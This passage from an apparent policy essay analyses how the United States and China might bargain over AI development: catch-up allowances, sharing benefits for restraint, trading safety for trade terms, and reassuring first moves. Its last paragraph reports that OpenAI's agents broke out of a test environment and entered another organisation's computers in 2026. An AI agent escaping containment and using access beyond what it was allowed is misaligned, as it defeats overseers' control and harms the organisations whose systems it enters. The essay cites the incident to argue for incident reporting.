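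An agreement could close the gap gradually by letting the follower grow faster than the leader, as the last line of the table shows. The leader would keep advancing, so its government would not have to shut anything down, and the follower could realistically catch up. This may be more acceptable than either immediate parity or a permanent ratio. However, American officials would still have to accept losing the lead and believe that China would stop accelerating once it caught up.

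Inspectors would have to establish each state's baseline as well as check later runs. Each state would want to declare a high baseline, because every later allowance depends on it. A waiting period would require inspectors to know when a company finished a model and whether its researchers had begun using it. Both are much harder to observe than the number of chips in a building.

### Sharing in return for restraint

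The leader can also compensate the follower for staying behind. Stafford and Trager (2022) developed this idea in *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and uses inspections to check that they are not making weapons. In their model, a leader can prevent a dangerous race by sharing technology with a follower that agrees to hold back, but only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

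Suppose, to simplify, that winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both states with nothing. If the states make a deal, they avoid both the race and the catastrophe and divide the 100. But once the follower has the leader's technology, it could break the deal and race on alone, at a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| | Two-month gap | Eight-month gap | 24-month gap |
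| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an open race ends in catastrophe | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Follower's chance of winning an open race, if there is no catastrophe | 45% | 30% | 2% |
| Follower's chance of winning if it takes the technology and cheats | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Leader's expected payoff from an open race | 38.5 | 49 | 96 |
| Share the follower needs to keep the deal | 72 | 40 | 8 |
| What the deal leaves for the leader | 28 | 60 | 92 |

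If the leader is eight months ahead, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 to the follower, so the follower keeps the deal if it gets at least 40. Giving it 40 leaves the leader 60, more than the 49 the leader expects from a race. If the leader is two months ahead, the shared technology would bring the follower so close to winning that it would need 72 to stay honest, and the leader would rather race than accept the remaining 28. If the leader is 24 months ahead, it can proceed carefully and still expect to win, so it has little reason to give the follower anything.

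American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, but whether a deal would work depends on the probabilities as well as this gap. The gap can also change during negotiations. If Chinese developers were about to catch up, an offer that would have worked last year might now be too risky for the United States.

The kind of cheating that the leader fears has happened with nuclear technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

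Sharing benefits is safer than sharing technology. The leader could give the follower money, medical discoveries or access to finished models that run in the leader's data centres. Suppose this left the follower, at a two-month gap, with a 60% chance of winning if it cheated, instead of 90%. The follower would then need 48 to keep the deal, leaving 52 for the leader, so a bargain would be possible after all.

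Compensation can also make a limit that favours one side acceptable to both. In the race model, if a limit preserved the American lead, the United States would keep to it at any risk above 5%, but China would do so only above 15%. At a risk of 13%, China would break it. If the United States gave China benefits worth 0.3 times the value of leading, the thresholds would become 8% for the United States and 12% for China, and both would have reason to comply at 13%.

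These terms keep the leader ahead while making second place more attractive. They partly meet the follower's rivalry objection and leave each country's regulators in charge of its own companies. But China would depend on continued American supply, and Ma has already warned against AI becoming an instrument of hegemony. The leader could stop sharing once the follower had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Sharing in regular instalments would protect both sides better than a single transfer, because each could stop when the other did.

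Inspectors would have to check the follower's restraint as closely as they would under a ceiling. China could easily see whether it was receiving the promised benefits, but would have more trouble finding out whether the United States was keeping a much stronger model for itself.

What China wants is also uncertain. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. If he is right, offering a second-tier chip would do little to persuade China to accept restraint. Offering better chips might do more, but it would also increase China's ability to cheat.

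### Should safety be part of a bargain?

Sheehan opposes offering China weaker export controls in exchange for work on safety. Safety is complex and keeps changing, so he thinks a government will do it badly if it acts only as a concession to a rival. He would leave the dialogue if weaker controls were all Chinese officials wanted. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, expect China to accept a limit only if refusing would leave it worse off, and they would use trade to make refusing worse.

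The better approach depends on what China would be promising. An insincere government could run superficial tests for dangerous abilities and report that it had found none. Outsiders would struggle to tell these from serious tests, so Sheehan's objection is persuasive when applied to promises of testing. A ceiling on training runs requires much less enthusiasm from the government. If inspectors can count the chips and check their use, it matters little whether a government complies because it fears a catastrophe or because it wants something in return.

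The two governments could hold two sets of talks, one for experts to exchange safety methods without conditions and another for negotiators to bargain over measurable limits. Holding the first AI dialogue within the trade talks may make it harder to keep these separate, since the same officials can easily link testing to tariffs or chips.

### Moves that reassure a rival

A state that wants to start cooperation can first try to show that it is not racing. Statements are weak evidence of this, because a racing government would say the same things. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is willing to hold back. If willing and unwilling governments are equally likely to endorse human control of AI, Beijing should still put the chance at 20% after a U.S. endorsement.

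Now suppose that Washington takes a step that 80% of willing governments would take but only 20% of unwilling ones, such as opening a leading data centre to Chinese inspectors. Beijing's estimate should rise to

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 50%.

The step is informative because it would damage a government with something to hide. Governments hesitate for the same reason, since inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and officials who disclosed them would look foolish if the rival gave nothing back.

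President Kennedy made a less risky first move in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests in August. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, and the United States could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union had done so. The United States had also completed a large series of tests the year before, so it gave up fairly little by pausing.

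The AI equivalent of a promise to halt nuclear tests would be for the United States not to exceed a stated size of training run while China stayed below it. The United States could decide for itself when to resume scaling up, without needing an international body. But China couldn't detect a violation from a distance as easily as it could a nuclear explosion, so the promise would reassure China only if it came with inspections. If the limit covered only runs larger than any yet attempted, it would constrain the United States first, as the leader, making the promise a greater sacrifice and more convincing to China.

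A smaller first step would be to report incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could agree that each country will report within three days any AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and enters another organisation's computers. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026, so the United States would already have had an incident to report. A government that wanted to conceal a reckless programme would find this promise harder to keep than a promise about human control.
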